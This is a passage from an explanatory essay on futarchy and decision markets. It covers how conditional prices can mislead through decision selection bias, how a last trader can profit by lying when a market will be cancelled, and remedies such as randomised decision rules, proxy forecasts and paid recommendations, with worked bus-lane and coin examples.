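He illustrates the bias with a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. In his diagram, the horizontal axis shows what the shares will be worth if the executive is dismissed, and the vertical axis shows what they will be worth if the executive stays. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies somewhere inside a tilted oval, with every point equally likely. A diagonal line separates the points where dismissal is better from those where keeping the executive is better. The centre of the oval, which is the traders' best estimate of both values, lies on the "dismiss"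 side.

The directors, however, know the exact point and will choose accordingly. Traders therefore price the shares conditional on dismissal by averaging the horizontal values over only the part of the oval where the directors would dismiss him. They price the shares conditional on his staying by averaging the vertical values over the other part. These two averages give an "apparent centre", which in Hanson's example lies on the "keep" side, so the price is higher conditional on his staying even though the traders, on their own information, would dismiss him.

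Two possible situations are enough to produce the same result. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the shares will be worth $100 if he goes and $90 if he stays, and a 30% chance that they will be worth $100 if he goes and $115 if he stays. On average, the shares will be worth $100 if he is dismissed and $97.50 if he is kept. But directors who know the situation will keep him only if the shares will then be worth $115. The conditional prices will therefore be $100 if he goes and $115 if he stays, which looks like a strong reason to keep him. The directors don't need these prices, since they already know the situation, but someone less well informed, such as a shareholder with a vote, may be misled by them.

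In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says he designed the oval as a worst case, in which the directors have perfect knowledge and the relation between the two values is the most damaging one. When he redraws the oval with other relations, the advice rarely changes from right to wrong, and he concludes that the problem is rare. But his ovals are hypothetical cases, not a sample of real decisions. He also counts only cases where the recommendation is reversed, but a council weighing bus lanes against their cost would also be misled by a gap of 7 points when the true effect was 2.

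### When the prices make the decision

Hanson's main answer is to remove the directors' discretion. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that isn't in the prices. If the prices determine the decision, a rail grant can influence the vote only by changing the prices, which everyone can see.

When a market's price determines a decision, it also determines which bets are refunded. The blogger Scott Alexander once suggested letting people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the person's appeal. Dynomight supposes that he reads only appeals with a price above 25%. The price of one appeal is 30%, and a trader who thinks the true chance is 20% considers selling. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25% and her bet will be refunded. If she is wrong, the price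 will stay up and she will lose money. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

Hanson analyses a two-coin case that the same blogger devised. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market in a contract that pays $1 for heads. A day before the markets close, the organisers reveal which way coin B always lands. At the close, they flip the coin with the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

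Anyone who had to choose a coin straight away should choose A. But a trader who buys a contract on B for 90 cents before the announcement can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, its price rises to nearly $1, the organisers flip it and she gains 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price falls sharply, the organisers flip A and she gets her 90 cents back. Competition among buyers therefore pushes B's price far above A's. Even if the organisers flip the wrong coin 1% of the time, a fair early price for B is about 99 cents.

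Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market. Traders bid B's price far above A's, although they all knew A had the better chance of heads. By the close everyone knew what B was, so the closing prices were right, and an organiser who looked only at them would have chosen correctly.

That protection disappears if nobody knows when the market will close. In the other version of the case, the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30 each day. If it is 1 they close the market, if it is 2 they reveal what B is, and otherwise they do nothing. The closing and the announcement are equally likely to come first. If the closing comes first while B has the higher price, they flip B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If the announcement comes first, bets on B stand only if B always lands heads. So a bet on B stands in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59, or 79.5%, of cases and wins in 59%. A fair price is 59/79.5, or about 74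 cents. With A at 60 cents, the organisers will flip B, the worse coin, if the market closes before the announcement.

The loss here is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. With the same daily draws, B will trade above 60 cents whenever its chance of always landing heads is more than about 43%. The organisers could therefore flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance, even if every trader acts sensibly.

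### What the payout theorem proves

A theorem about refunds shows that changing the payment formula can't make every trader bid their full estimate. Suppose a trader pays *x*, the market closes at a price *y*, and the outcome is *z*. The exchange can pay any amount *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), except that it must return *x* if *y* is below a threshold *c*.

Now take two traders who are considering the if-adopted contract. They agree on the nonzero chance that the market will close below *c*, and on how likely every combination of *y* and *z* is when it closes at *c* or higher. They disagree only about what the bus lanes would do in the cases where the price is too low for adoption. For example, both think there is a 50% chance that the market will close at *c* or higher, and that the commute would then be short with probability 70%. In the cases where it closes below *c*, one thinks the lanes would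 give a 50% chance of a short commute, and the other thinks 10%. Their overall estimates of P(outcome | do(adopt)) are therefore 60% and 40%.

In every case where they disagree, both get *x* back. Their expected payments are therefore the same whatever formula the exchange chooses, so they should be willing to pay the same price.

An earlier version of the theorem assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. A reader noticed that this assumption was too weak, because a formula's payouts might depend on more than the average. The corrected version assumes that the traders agree on the full probability distribution of outcomes above the threshold, and its proof works for any formula.

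The theorem doesn't show that the market will pick the worse policy. Futarchy only requires the better policy to have the higher price, which is easier than getting every trader to report a full estimate. The theorem also depends on traders being unsure where the price will close. If a trader knows that the market will close above the threshold, an ordinary contract rewards her for bidding what she believes. This is why much of the dispute is about the last few minutes of trading.

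### A proposal that passes when the news is good

Someone who drafts proposals could exploit the bias. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a hypothetical organisation that has its own tradable token and uses conditional token prices to decide what to fund. A proposal passes if the if-adopted price is at least 2% above the if-rejected price.

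A proposer asks for $600,000 for a growth campaign before anyone knows whether it will include a joint promotion with a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders with the promotion and $100,000 without it. The promotion has a 20% chance of happening, so the average result is 0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 − $600,000, a loss of $280,000. Suppose $300,000 of value moves the token price by 1%. If the organisation were certain to fund the campaign, the if-adopted price would be 0.9907, compared with 1.00 if it were rejected, and the proposal would fail.

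But traders expect the missing detail to emerge while the market is open, and they expect the proposal to pass mainly if the promotion goes ahead. In that case the campaign is worth $600,000 more than it costs, which puts the if-adopted price at 1.02, exactly enough to pass. The traders are right about what the token will be worth if the proposal passes, but the proposal as submitted loses money on average.

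The post concedes that this is a simplification, because some campaigns without the promotion would also pass and traders would allow for them. It calls the effect "self-limiting, but not self-cancelling". With these figures, the effect is severely limited. If a tenth of the campaigns without the promotion pass, the average campaign that passes is worth about $286,000 more than it costs, which gives an if-adopted price of about 1.0095. That would clear a hurdle of 0.5% but not one of 2%. The organisation would still gain on average from the campaigns it funded, though less than if it had waited for the detail and refused the bad ones.

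The risk is greater if the rule averages prices over several days, because high prices from before the bad news still count toward the average. This gives the proposer a reason to leave details open and let them emerge during the averaging period, whether the proposal is good or bad.

Well-informed traders may not correct the error. Someone who knows that the campaign is probably poor could buy the if-adopted token while it is cheap and place an order to sell it just below the passing price. If the price rises far enough for the proposal to pass, the token will already have sold at a profit. If the proposal fails, the exchange refunds the purchase. The trader can therefore make money by pushing the price in the wrong direction.

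### How defenders of futarchy reply

Hanson accepts that both coin cases produce badly biased prices, but he points out that in both, traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He calls the flaw minor because he thinks practical markets can avoid that sequence. The coin cases are consistent with his view, since the error disappears if everyone knows what coin B is before the last trades. It is unclear how often a real organisation can make the relevant information available that early.

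In 2025 Hanson also replied more broadly to the objection that conditional prices show only correlations. Traders compete to win bets, so prices will settle on whichever reading of "the chance of X if A" wins the most money, and he argues that decision makers should use the same reading. Traders who know everything the decision maker knows should also agree with them about what causes what. This argument is convincing when adoption brings no news, but when it does, the contract still pays on what follows adoption, so traders win by including the news. In the rail-grant example, 62 cents is the most profitable estimate of the chance of a short commute given adoption, but it is 3.5 points too high as an estimate of what the lanes would do.

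Another defence is that decision makers are often erratic, so prices should reflect at least part of the causal effect even without special rules. If a company might hire a bad designer and keep him whatever the share price does, traders have to consider what a bad designer would do to the company. The same applies to a government that might ignore the markets when it sets tariffs. How much of the effect prices reflect depends on where the unpredictability comes from. If a fifth of the council's votes on bus lanes depended on chance alone, the spurious gap in the rail-grant example would fall from 7 points to 5.6. Removing it would take far more randomness. And if the council departs from the prices because it has private information, its unpredictability makes the problem worse. An organisation could also create randomness deliberately by promising to make a small share of its decisions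 by lottery, but that is part of choosing a decision rule.

A more precise defence focuses on the trader whose bid makes an option win. Suppose a bent coin has a 40% chance of heads and the organisers will flip it only if its contract closes above 50 cents. Buying at 45 cents may be sensible. If nobody learns anything, the price stays below 50 cents and the buyer gets a refund. If the price rises, somebody has probably learned that the coin is better than it looked. But the trader who pushes the price from 49 to 51 cents can't reason this way, because her own bid will make the organisers flip the coin. Unless she has good information herself, she expects to lose 11 cents. A trader who accidentally pushed the price above 50 cents with five minutes left should therefore sell.

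So the bias should be worst for options with little chance of winning and shrink as an option comes close to winning. For example, amputation might be the best treatment for 1% of patients with some disease. Before the test results arrive, traders could safely bid up "amputate", knowing that nobody will operate unless the tests support it. The price would be a poor guide to what amputation does to an average patient, but it wouldn't cause needless operations. A council could therefore trust the choice of the winning option more than the size of the price gap.

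The argument works for the final bid before a decision. Earlier bids are different if information may still arrive. In the coin case with daily draws, a trader who knows that B has only a 45% chance of heads can pay 61 cents for it and put it in the lead. If the market closes that day, she has made a bad bet, but over all the cases in which her bet stands, B lands heads about 62% of the time. Her bid is therefore profitable even though it may decide the choice. There is also a practical problem. If honest bidding is profitable only at the end, traders have a reason to wait, and the council will learn little from earlier prices.

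### The bronze bull

Critics have gone further, arguing that a binding market can create its own common causes. For example, building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, as a monument to prosperity, would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of good times. The if-adopted price will then include the value of those good times as well as the cost of the statue.

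The price gap in this argument is the difference in welfare between good times and bad, multiplied by how much more likely good times are after approval than after rejection, plus the effect of the statue. Suppose the national index is 50 points higher in good times than in bad, the chance of good times is 60% given approval and 40% given rejection, and the statue lowers the index by 1 point. The gap is then 50 × 0.2 − 1, or 9 points in favour of building it. Conversely, if traders take approval of a bailout as a sign of an approaching crisis, the same arithmetic could lead to the rejection of a bailout that would raise welfare by 3 points, because the gap would be −10 + 3, or −7.

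The belief that a policy will be approved in good times can sustain itself. A trader with good news about the economy expects approval, so she buys the if-adopted contract rather than tie up money in a bet that will be refunded. Her purchase makes approval in good times more likely, which confirms the belief. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, a pattern that lasts only because people expect it.

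This is a serious objection to markets that stay open while news about the economy arrives. It is strongest when each trader knows little about the economy, which is also when pooling their information would be most useful. The objection is weaker at the moment of decision. If the decision depends only on the prices and traders can see a minute beforehand that the statue will win, its approval tells them nothing new about the economy. The if-adopted price should then be their best estimate of welfare with a statue, whether the economy is doing well or badly.

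### Remedies that need no lottery

The easiest remedy is to measure the outcome well after the decision, but this removes only reverse causation. Dynomight imagines a bad chief executive at a company that a billionaire has just bought. The billionaire is rumoured to hate the executive and to want to ruin the company out of spite. Even if the bets concern the share price two years later, dismissing him next month would suggest that the rumour was true, so the market would appear to favour keeping him.

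The exchange can also open separate markets for each state of a suspected common cause. If it opened one pair of contracts for futures in which the rail grant arrives and another for futures in which it doesn't, the adoption and rejection contracts would both be priced at 76 cents in the first pair and 41 cents in the second, so the false gap would disappear. This removes only the common causes that the organisers think of, and each one doubles the number of markets among which the same traders have to divide their money. The organisers also have to avoid splitting the markets by anything that the policy itself affects. Splitting them by the number of bus passengers, for example, would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure.

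The remedy for hidden information is to disclose it. Insiders can trade on it, as Hanson recommended in his 2002 slides, and the decision maker can publish it. If the councillors have published their confidential survey, or the engineers who wrote it have already traded on it, traders no longer learn anything about its contents from a yes vote. Intentions are harder to disclose. NATO's leaders could release every document they had, and traders would still have to guess at their temperament. In markets for outside proposals, organisers could refuse any proposal that leaves out an important detail, which would have stopped the growth campaign. But someone would then have to monitor the reviewers, because they could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's.

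Fixing and announcing the time of the decision removes the bias caused by news that arrives between the price and the choice, whether the news concerns a common cause or the policy itself. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying extra for information just before it begins, so that nobody holds back a discovery until the measurement has started. If an organisation can't say when it will decide, he would run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as an added option. In the coin case with daily draws, traders would choose each day between A, B and waiting, and none of them would profit from expecting a later announcement to cancel a bad bet. The city could do this before each monthly council meeting, but every extra market needs its own informed traders.

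FutureSearch, which uses conditional forecasts for decisions such as grants, has similar conditions. A specific person must be making the decision and supply the context, and the decision must be soon and hard to undo. Supplying the context helps with the problem of hidden information, and a short wait leaves less time for a common cause to affect both the decision and the outcome. FutureSearch worries most about silent failures, in which a decision maker wrongly believes a forecast is causal. A council couldn't detect this mistake from a price gap, so it would have to check the conditions itself.

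For elections, where voters won't let a market decide, Hanson has proposed letting the bets stand only if the result is extremely close. Small accidents such as rain in one district then settle who wins, so who wins has little connection to the state of the country. This removes most factors that would affect both the election result and later outcomes, without anyone having to identify them. However, it estimates the effect of a candidate who barely wins, which may differ from that of one who wins easily. For example, a candidate who refuses to accept close results could cause riots that a clear result would have prevented.

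When the prices alone decide, the decision maker has no choice to make and so can't base one on hidden information. Common causes can then affect the decision only through the prices. The contract has to be conditional on the decision that the prices control. If it refers to the chief executive's departure, it will also cover departures forced by a hostile buyer, and the bias returns. It should refer to the board's vote under the rule, just as the bus-lane contract should refer to the council's vote. In January 2026, Hanson added a note to his essay that Scott Alexander thinks he has a solution to the bias. Hanson didn't say whether he agrees.

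A binding rule at a fixed moment is the most complete of these remedies, but it leaves one of the two prices unreliable. Once traders are sure that the council will adopt the bus lanes, they know that every bet conditional on rejection will be refunded. They then have no financial reason to avoid pricing the outcome without bus lanes far too low, or to correct that price. The belief that only a failing country would turn down a bronze bull could persist indefinitely for the same reason, because if the country always builds the bull, bets on what would happen without it never settle.

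## Setting a decision rule that keeps traders honest

The simplest decision rule is to choose the option with the higher price. A trader can then profit by lowering a price she knows is already too low, because if that option loses, the exchange cancels every bet on it, including hers. This can work even if she doesn't care whether the city gets its bus lanes, as long as one option's price is further from the truth than the other's.

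### How a cancelled market rewards a lie

The arithmetic is easiest if traders state probabilities and the exchange pays them by formula. Say a trader who replaces the current price with her own estimate receives $10,000 × ln(new ÷ old), where "old" and "new" are the probabilities assigned to the outcome that occurs, before and after her trade. If she moves the probability of a short commute from 0.50 to 0.60, she gains $1,823 if the commute is short and pays $2,231 if it is long. An automated market maker that sells contracts can produce the same payments, so the argument doesn't depend on the format.

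This logarithmic formula is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means she expects to earn the most only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the part of her expected payment that she controls is proportional to *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

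Now take a council that adopts the bus lanes if the if-adopted price is higher and rejects them otherwise. The if-adopted price is 0.60 and the if-rejected price is 0.30. The last trader before the close knows that the true chances are 0.62 and 0.60. If she reports both, the council adopts the scheme, the exchange cancels the if-rejected market, and she earns only for her small correction to the other price:

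$10,000 × (0.62 ln(0.62/0.60) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.40)) ≈ $8

Suppose she instead reports 0.59 for adoption and the true 0.60 for rejection. The council rejects the scheme, the exchange cancels the market in which she lied, and she earns for her large correction to the if-rejected price:

$10,000 × (0.60 ln(0.60/0.30) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.70)) ≈ $1,920

The city's chance of a short commute falls by two percentage points. Even a trader who refuses to lie has little reason to share what she knows about what would happen if the council rejected the bus lanes, because correcting that price earns her nothing. If she leaves it alone, the council will see a gap of 32 points when the true gap is 2, and it may pay far too much for the lanes.

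Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give every trader a reason to report honestly. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and a 40% chance for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If he reports this, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because his wind forecast matches the market's. If he reports one third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. Under the quadratic scoring rule in the example, he then expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for correcting the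 solar forecast.

Both liars trade last, and lying is much riskier when others can still trade afterwards. Someone who restored the bus-lane price from 0.59 to 0.62 would expect to earn about $19, and the liar would then expect to lose about $10 on a market she had hoped would be cancelled. But $19 is little reward for watching a market until its final minute, and a liar who moves the price only as far as needed to change the decision leaves the least profit for anyone who corrects it. The manipulation is therefore most plausible in a thin market, where one engineer may know much more than everyone else and nobody is waiting to trade after her.

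### Giving every option a chance

The repair is a randomised decision rule with larger payments for unlikely choices. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give every option a positive probability φ (the Greek letter phi) of being the one carried out. Once the draw has settled the choice, the exchange multiplies all payments in that branch by 1/φ. Write *A* for the trader's expected score in the adopted branch, *R* for her expected score in the rejected branch, and φ₁ and φ₂ for the chances of the two options. Then

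expected payment = φ₁ × (1/φ₁) × *A* + φ₂ × (1/φ₂) × *R*

= *A* + *R*

The chances no longer affect her average earnings, so she can't gain by changing them. She earns on average what she would earn if the city could try both policies and settle both markets. In the bus-lane case, an honest report is now worth about $1,929 ($8 + $1,920, with both figures rounded). The lie still earns $1,920 in one market but loses $10 in the other, for a total of $1,910.

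The council can still let the prices guide it, for example by giving the option with the higher price a 95% chance and the other 5%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) points out that traders don't need to know these figures while they trade, as long as they trust that no option's chance will be zero. The weighting also removes decision selection bias if the draw depends only on the published probabilities, because when late news makes an option unlikely, its market pays proportionately more if that option is drawn.

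Dynomight applies the same idea to appeals from Scott Alexander's banned commenters. If an appeal's price closes above 25%, Alexander reads it and the bet stands at $1 against $4. If the price closes lower, he rolls a ten-sided die, reads the appeal only on a ten, and multiplies the stakes by ten. A trader who thinks the price is too high can now sell without fearing that lowering it will cancel her bet. Nobody has to forecast what happens to an unread appeal, so appeals priced above 25% don't need a random chance of going unread. Similarly, a council that already knew how commutes would develop without bus lanes would only have to guarantee some chance of adopting them.

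Chen and colleagues also proved that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every option has a positive chance of being selected. If two traders disagree only about an option that has no chance of selection, no payment formula can make both of them strictly prefer to report honestly.

This guarantee covers one report at a time. A trader with several turns may still bluff early, let others follow her, and profit later by correcting them, as she could in an ordinary prediction market. The guarantee also assumes that traders care only about their average winnings, which becomes less plausible as the payments grow.

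### What the lottery costs

At φ = 0.05, payments are 20 times larger. The table shows what the honest bus-lane trader faces if the council adopts the scheme with 95% probability and rejects it with 5%.

| Result | Chance | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, commute under 40 minutes | 58.9% | gains $345 |
| Adopted, commute 40 minutes or more | 36.1% | loses $540 |
| Rejected, commute under 40 minutes | 3% | gains $138,629 |
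| Rejected, commute 40 minutes or more | 2% | loses $111,923 |

The average is still $1,929, but the standard deviation is about $28,700. Most people who know about traffic would refuse a 2% risk of losing $112,000, and the exchange would have to collect that sum as a deposit from anyone who accepted, to guarantee payment. A cautious trader would correct the price only part of the way, or stay out.

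Wang and Pfeiffer's design limits the trader's loss. She buys contracts at the usual price and gets no refund, but a winning contract in the chosen branch pays 1/φ dollars instead of $1. With a market maker that matches the logarithmic rule, moving the if-rejected price from 0.30 to 0.60 costs her $5,596, which is the most she can lose on that trade. She then holds about 12,500 contracts, each of which pays $20 if the council draws rejection and the commute is short. Her expected profit hasn't changed, but the organiser now has a 3% risk of paying her about $245,000 more than she put in. A related design in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) passes the organiser's risk to an insurer. The organiser would then pay a premium instead of risking a rare large bill, if an insurer would cover a small and unfamiliar market.

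The budget also sets a lower limit on φ. For each option, Chen and colleagues take the largest total payment that the final forecasts could require before weighting and divide it by the budget. The result is the smallest chance the decision maker can afford to give that option, and all the remaining probability can go to the favourite. No budget is large enough for a rule that lets an option's chance fall towards zero. Suppose the bus-lane market opened at 0.60 and 0.30 and closed at 0.62 and 0.60. The largest payments are $328 in the adopted branch and $6,931 in the rejected branch. With a budget of $100,000, the council must reject the scheme at least 6.9% of the time. With $1 million, it can reduce that to 0.7%.

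The lottery also sometimes selects the worse policy. The average loss is φ multiplied by the difference between the options, so a 5% chance of rejecting the better one loses the city a tenth of a percentage point when the true gap is 2 points, and 2 points when the true gap is 40. The average loss is smallest when the options are close, which is also when a small lie can most easily reverse the choice. But a city that makes only one decision and draws the wrong option loses the full difference.

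### Using the lottery less often

Several proposals limit the lottery to a few cases. In a 2006 article quoted in his *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagined a decision maker who rolls two dice and, only if both show a one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Traders' bets would count only in that case. Dynomight describes a similar version with a 20-sided die. If the die lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker can do as they like, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides.

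Here the chance that a bet stands doesn't depend on the prices, so ordinary refundable bets keep traders honest without any weighting. The lie about bus lanes would still mislead the council on 19 rolls out of 20, but the liar would earn nothing from it. The drawback is that each option comes up by lot only once in 40 times, which shrinks the honest trader's reward from $1,929 to $48. The organiser could restore the reward by multiplying the stakes by 40, but that would also bring back the alarming gains and losses.

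Hanson has more recently suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to do much less harm than sometimes adopting a change that traders expected to make things worse, since the organisation just carries on as before. The random rejections also give traders a reason to price the if-rejected contract properly when everyone expects adoption.

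The rail-grant example, where the whole gap between 0.62 and 0.55 is spurious, suggests that the contracts need to be conditional on the random draw, at least if the council makes its own decisions. If a lottery overturned 5% of the council's yes votes, the if-rejected price would rise only to about 0.553, because most rejections would still be the council's own. An if-rejected contract that stood only after a random rejection would cover cases just like the adopted ones, with the same 60% chance of a grant. Its price would therefore be 0.62, which would remove the false gap. This condition matters less in a binding market, where traders who expect the proposal to pass know that only the lottery can stop it.

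Random rejection doesn't make the adopted branch safe, as Hanson acknowledges. A proposal that fails still has no chance of adoption, so the theorem applies, and a trader can lie to get a bad proposal through. If the numbers in the first example are reversed, the if-adopted price is 0.30 but should be 0.60, and the if-rejected price is 0.60 but should be 0.62. If the last trader reports honestly, the council rejects the scheme and she earns about $8. If she instead lowers the if-rejected price to just below 0.60 and corrects the if-adopted price, the council adopts the scheme 95% of the time and she expects to earn about $1,824.

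### Doing without a lottery

Another approach is to pay traders for forecasting something that the exchange will observe whatever the council decides. The simplest version in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses a private signal that the decision maker already has. The council might ask an engineer for sealed opinions on whether each option would lead to short commutes. Traders forecast the opinions, the council opens them after trading ends, and the exchange pays everyone. Because no market is cancelled, nobody gains by steering the decision, and the council can always choose the option that looks best.

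The council has to convert these forecasts back into chances of success. In the simulations that accompany the proposal, a signal is right two thirds of the time. If an option's chance of success is *s*, the chance of a favourable signal is (2/3)*s* + (1/3)(1 − *s*), or (1 + *s*)/3. Chances of 62% and 60% become forecasts of 54.0% and 53.3%. The 2-point gap shrinks to 0.7 points, which trading noise could easily hide.

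The method also requires the signal and the traders' information to be independent given the true outcome. If the engineer and the traders rely on the same faulty traffic model, the traders will earn money by predicting the engineer's mistake. The envelope must also stay sealed during trading, which conflicts with the earlier advice to publish what the council knows. Secrecy doesn't bias the prices here, because the bets settle on the signal rather than on what follows the decision.

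Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a council without a signal of its own. The council can give one adviser a share of the benefit from a good decision and use that adviser's signal, or it can question two people separately and pay them when they agree. Paying for agreement alone would encourage both to say "yes" every time, so the formula compares their answers over several tasks and penalises blind agreement. The evidence so far comes from simulations of the first version with two options, in which learning programs performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the information.

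If the council needs only a choice, it can pay one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that this works without a lottery for a broad class of decision makers, including any who want the highest expected value. For example, the council could ask the expert to name an option and state its chance *p* of a short commute, then pay her $10,000 × (2*p* − *p*²) if the commute is short and charge her $10,000 × *p*² if it is long. Her expected payment is highest when she states the true chance, and it then equals $10,000 times the square of that chance. She expects $3,844 for recommending adoption at 0.62 and $3,600 for recommending rejection at 0.60, so she recommends the better option. This avoids the problem with the decision market, which made the option with the worst price attractive by paying traders for improving on the previous price.

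The council learns much less this way. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2020 that when reports determine the decision, an expert can be led to reveal truthfully only the value of the recommended option. The council would hear that bus lanes have a 62% chance of success but would have no reliable figure for rejection, and therefore no price gap to weigh against the cost. The method also doesn't combine what many people know. Wang and Pfeiffer consider how to pay several advisers who may disagree an open problem.

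Rubi Hudson's joint scoring rules use competition instead. Two forecasters report on every option, and each receives their own score minus the other's. Suppose both have the same information and one reports honestly. Whichever option the council picks, the other can expect at best to match the honest score, so she has nothing to gain by steering the decision. But if one forecaster knows more, she will again prefer the option where her advantage is greatest. The bus-lane trader is in this position because she is in effect scored against the old price of 0.30. The rules therefore suit two copies of the same forecasting program better than a crowd of people with different local knowledge.

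The methods depend on different assumptions about the people involved:

| Method | Risk | Collusion | Outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every option possible, payments multiplied by 1/φ | Traders care only about average winnings, and the organiser can cover rare large bills | A group can do what one trader with several turns can do, including bluff | Traders gain nothing from the decision itself |
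| Random rejection of 5% of accepted proposals | Stakes stay ordinary unless contracts stand only after the draw | A group can still push a bad proposal through | Same |
| Bets stand only in a random minority of cases | Traders accept tiny average rewards or very large stakes | Same as for 1/φ payments | Same, and a lie costs the liar very little |
| Proxy forecasts | Stakes stay ordinary | Traders have no contact with whoever supplies the signal | That person reports the signal honestly |
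| Payment for a recommendation | The expert accepts gains and losses that depend partly on luck | There is only one expert | The payment outweighs any private benefit |
| Joint scoring | Forecasters receive a fee, since their scores add up to zero | The two don't coordinate their reports | Neither gains from the decision itself |

The weakness described in the last column is serious. Under the 1/φ payments, honesty was worth only $19 more than the lie, so a shopkeeper who valued rejection at even $25 would do better by lying. Lovén and colleagues note that randomisation can't correct for a stake that the organiser doesn't control. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how to compensate an expert for the benefit she gives up by being honest, but the organiser must know roughly how large that benefit is. Monroe and Waggoner's *Public Projects with Preferences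 and Predictions* (2024) combines 1/φ payments with a vote whose result is partly random. It shows that a group choosing between two projects will do nearly as well as possible if no member's stake is large compared with the total benefit.

### Whether a government would obey the draw

A randomised rule works only if traders believe that the council will follow it. Once the market has closed, the council has its forecasts and good reason to ignore a draw that selects the worse option. Ignoring it would also save money, because payments are largest when the unlikely option is chosen. If traders expect the council to ignore such draws, they again have an incentive to lie. For example, if payments assume a 95% chance that the council picks the favourite, but it always does, an honest report is worth about $9 and the lie about $2,000.

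In 2011, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a manager who uses their market to hire a programmer must be willing to hire the slower candidate, which they called "simply not credible behavior". They thought decision markets would probably need a more credible mechanism before anyone could use them in practice. Brown and McCormick's *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), funded by an organisation governed by holders of a crypto token, cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation and still describes making real decisions through such markets as generally a hard problem.

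A city could strengthen its promise by passing the rule as a by-law, having an outside body roll the die in public, and placing the money for traders in a separate account beforehand. But a later council could repeal the by-law. The city would also have to tell residents that it had cancelled a scheme with better prospects because of a die roll, and it would struggle to show them the benefit, which is more honest trading in future markets.

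Governments use lotteries to decide who gets a policy first or who gets one of a limited number of places. Mexico randomly selected 320 of 506 rural communities to receive its Progresa cash grants from 1998, and the others joined later. In 2008 Oregon drew names from a waiting list for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Finland randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people for a two-year trial of a basic income that began in 2017. Each draw was among many people or places, and officials could defend it as a fair way to share something scarce or as a test before a larger commitment, without having to impose on the whole country a policy that had just been forecast to do badly.

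The bus-lane scheme could use the same structure. Suppose it covers 20 main roads, and the council randomly picks ten to get their lanes in 2027 while the other ten wait until 2029. Each road has two contracts, one that stands if the road is in the early group and one that stands if it is in the late group. Whichever stands settles on the average commute in 2028 of people who live along that road. Every road has a 50% chance of being in either group, whatever the prices, so refundable bets are enough and half of them stand. The council can also compare the average price gap with the actual difference in commutes between the two groups, which it couldn't do with a single citywide decision.

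This design measures something narrower than what the council originally asked about. Drivers may switch from the early roads to the late ones and slow traffic there, which would make the lanes look better than they are. Ten separate lanes may also help less than a connected network, and a two-year delay shows only the early effects. Contracts on commutes across the whole city would avoid the first two problems, but the city can only build the whole network or none of it.

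Research grants are easier to randomise, because a funder can already pay for only some of the proposals it receives. Dynomight suggests collecting proposals for a hundred expensive randomised trials and opening a market on the result of each. The funder would pick 5% of the trials at random, pay for them as written and settle those bets. It would refund the bets on the rest and use their market prices to choose another 10% to fund. Some of the randomly chosen trials might be dull, but the funder would still learn from them, and outsiders could easily check whether it kept its promise to run five of the hundred.

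A government can't divide a war, a treaty or a national interest rate in this way. It could still use proxy forecasts or a paid recommendation for such decisions if it found a signal or an adviser independent enough to trust. Otherwise it would have to use a market without a lottery and accept that the last well-informed trader may have a reason to mislead it.

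## Attracting enough informed trading

A payment rule that rewards honesty is no use if the people who understand the city's traffic never trade. They have several reasons not to, and most are stronger in a decision market than in an election market.

### Why an offer to bet is a warning

Suppose the if-adopted contract is worth either 80 cents or 40 cents, with equal chances, and only one traffic engineer knows which. Everyone else values it at 60 cents. If a resident offers to buy at 60, the engineer will sell only when the contract is worth 40, so the resident will lose 20 cents. Offering 50 only cuts the loss to 10. The resident is safe offering 40, but the engineer gains nothing by selling at that price. A sensible resident makes no offer, so the price never reflects what the engineer knows.

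Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that once people have insured themselves against their risks, one trader can gain only if another loses, so rational people should refuse to bet with each other even when they know different things. He adds that traders also have to choose the same contract at the same time. Anyone who leaves an offer standing risks having a quicker trader accept it at the old price after news arrives.

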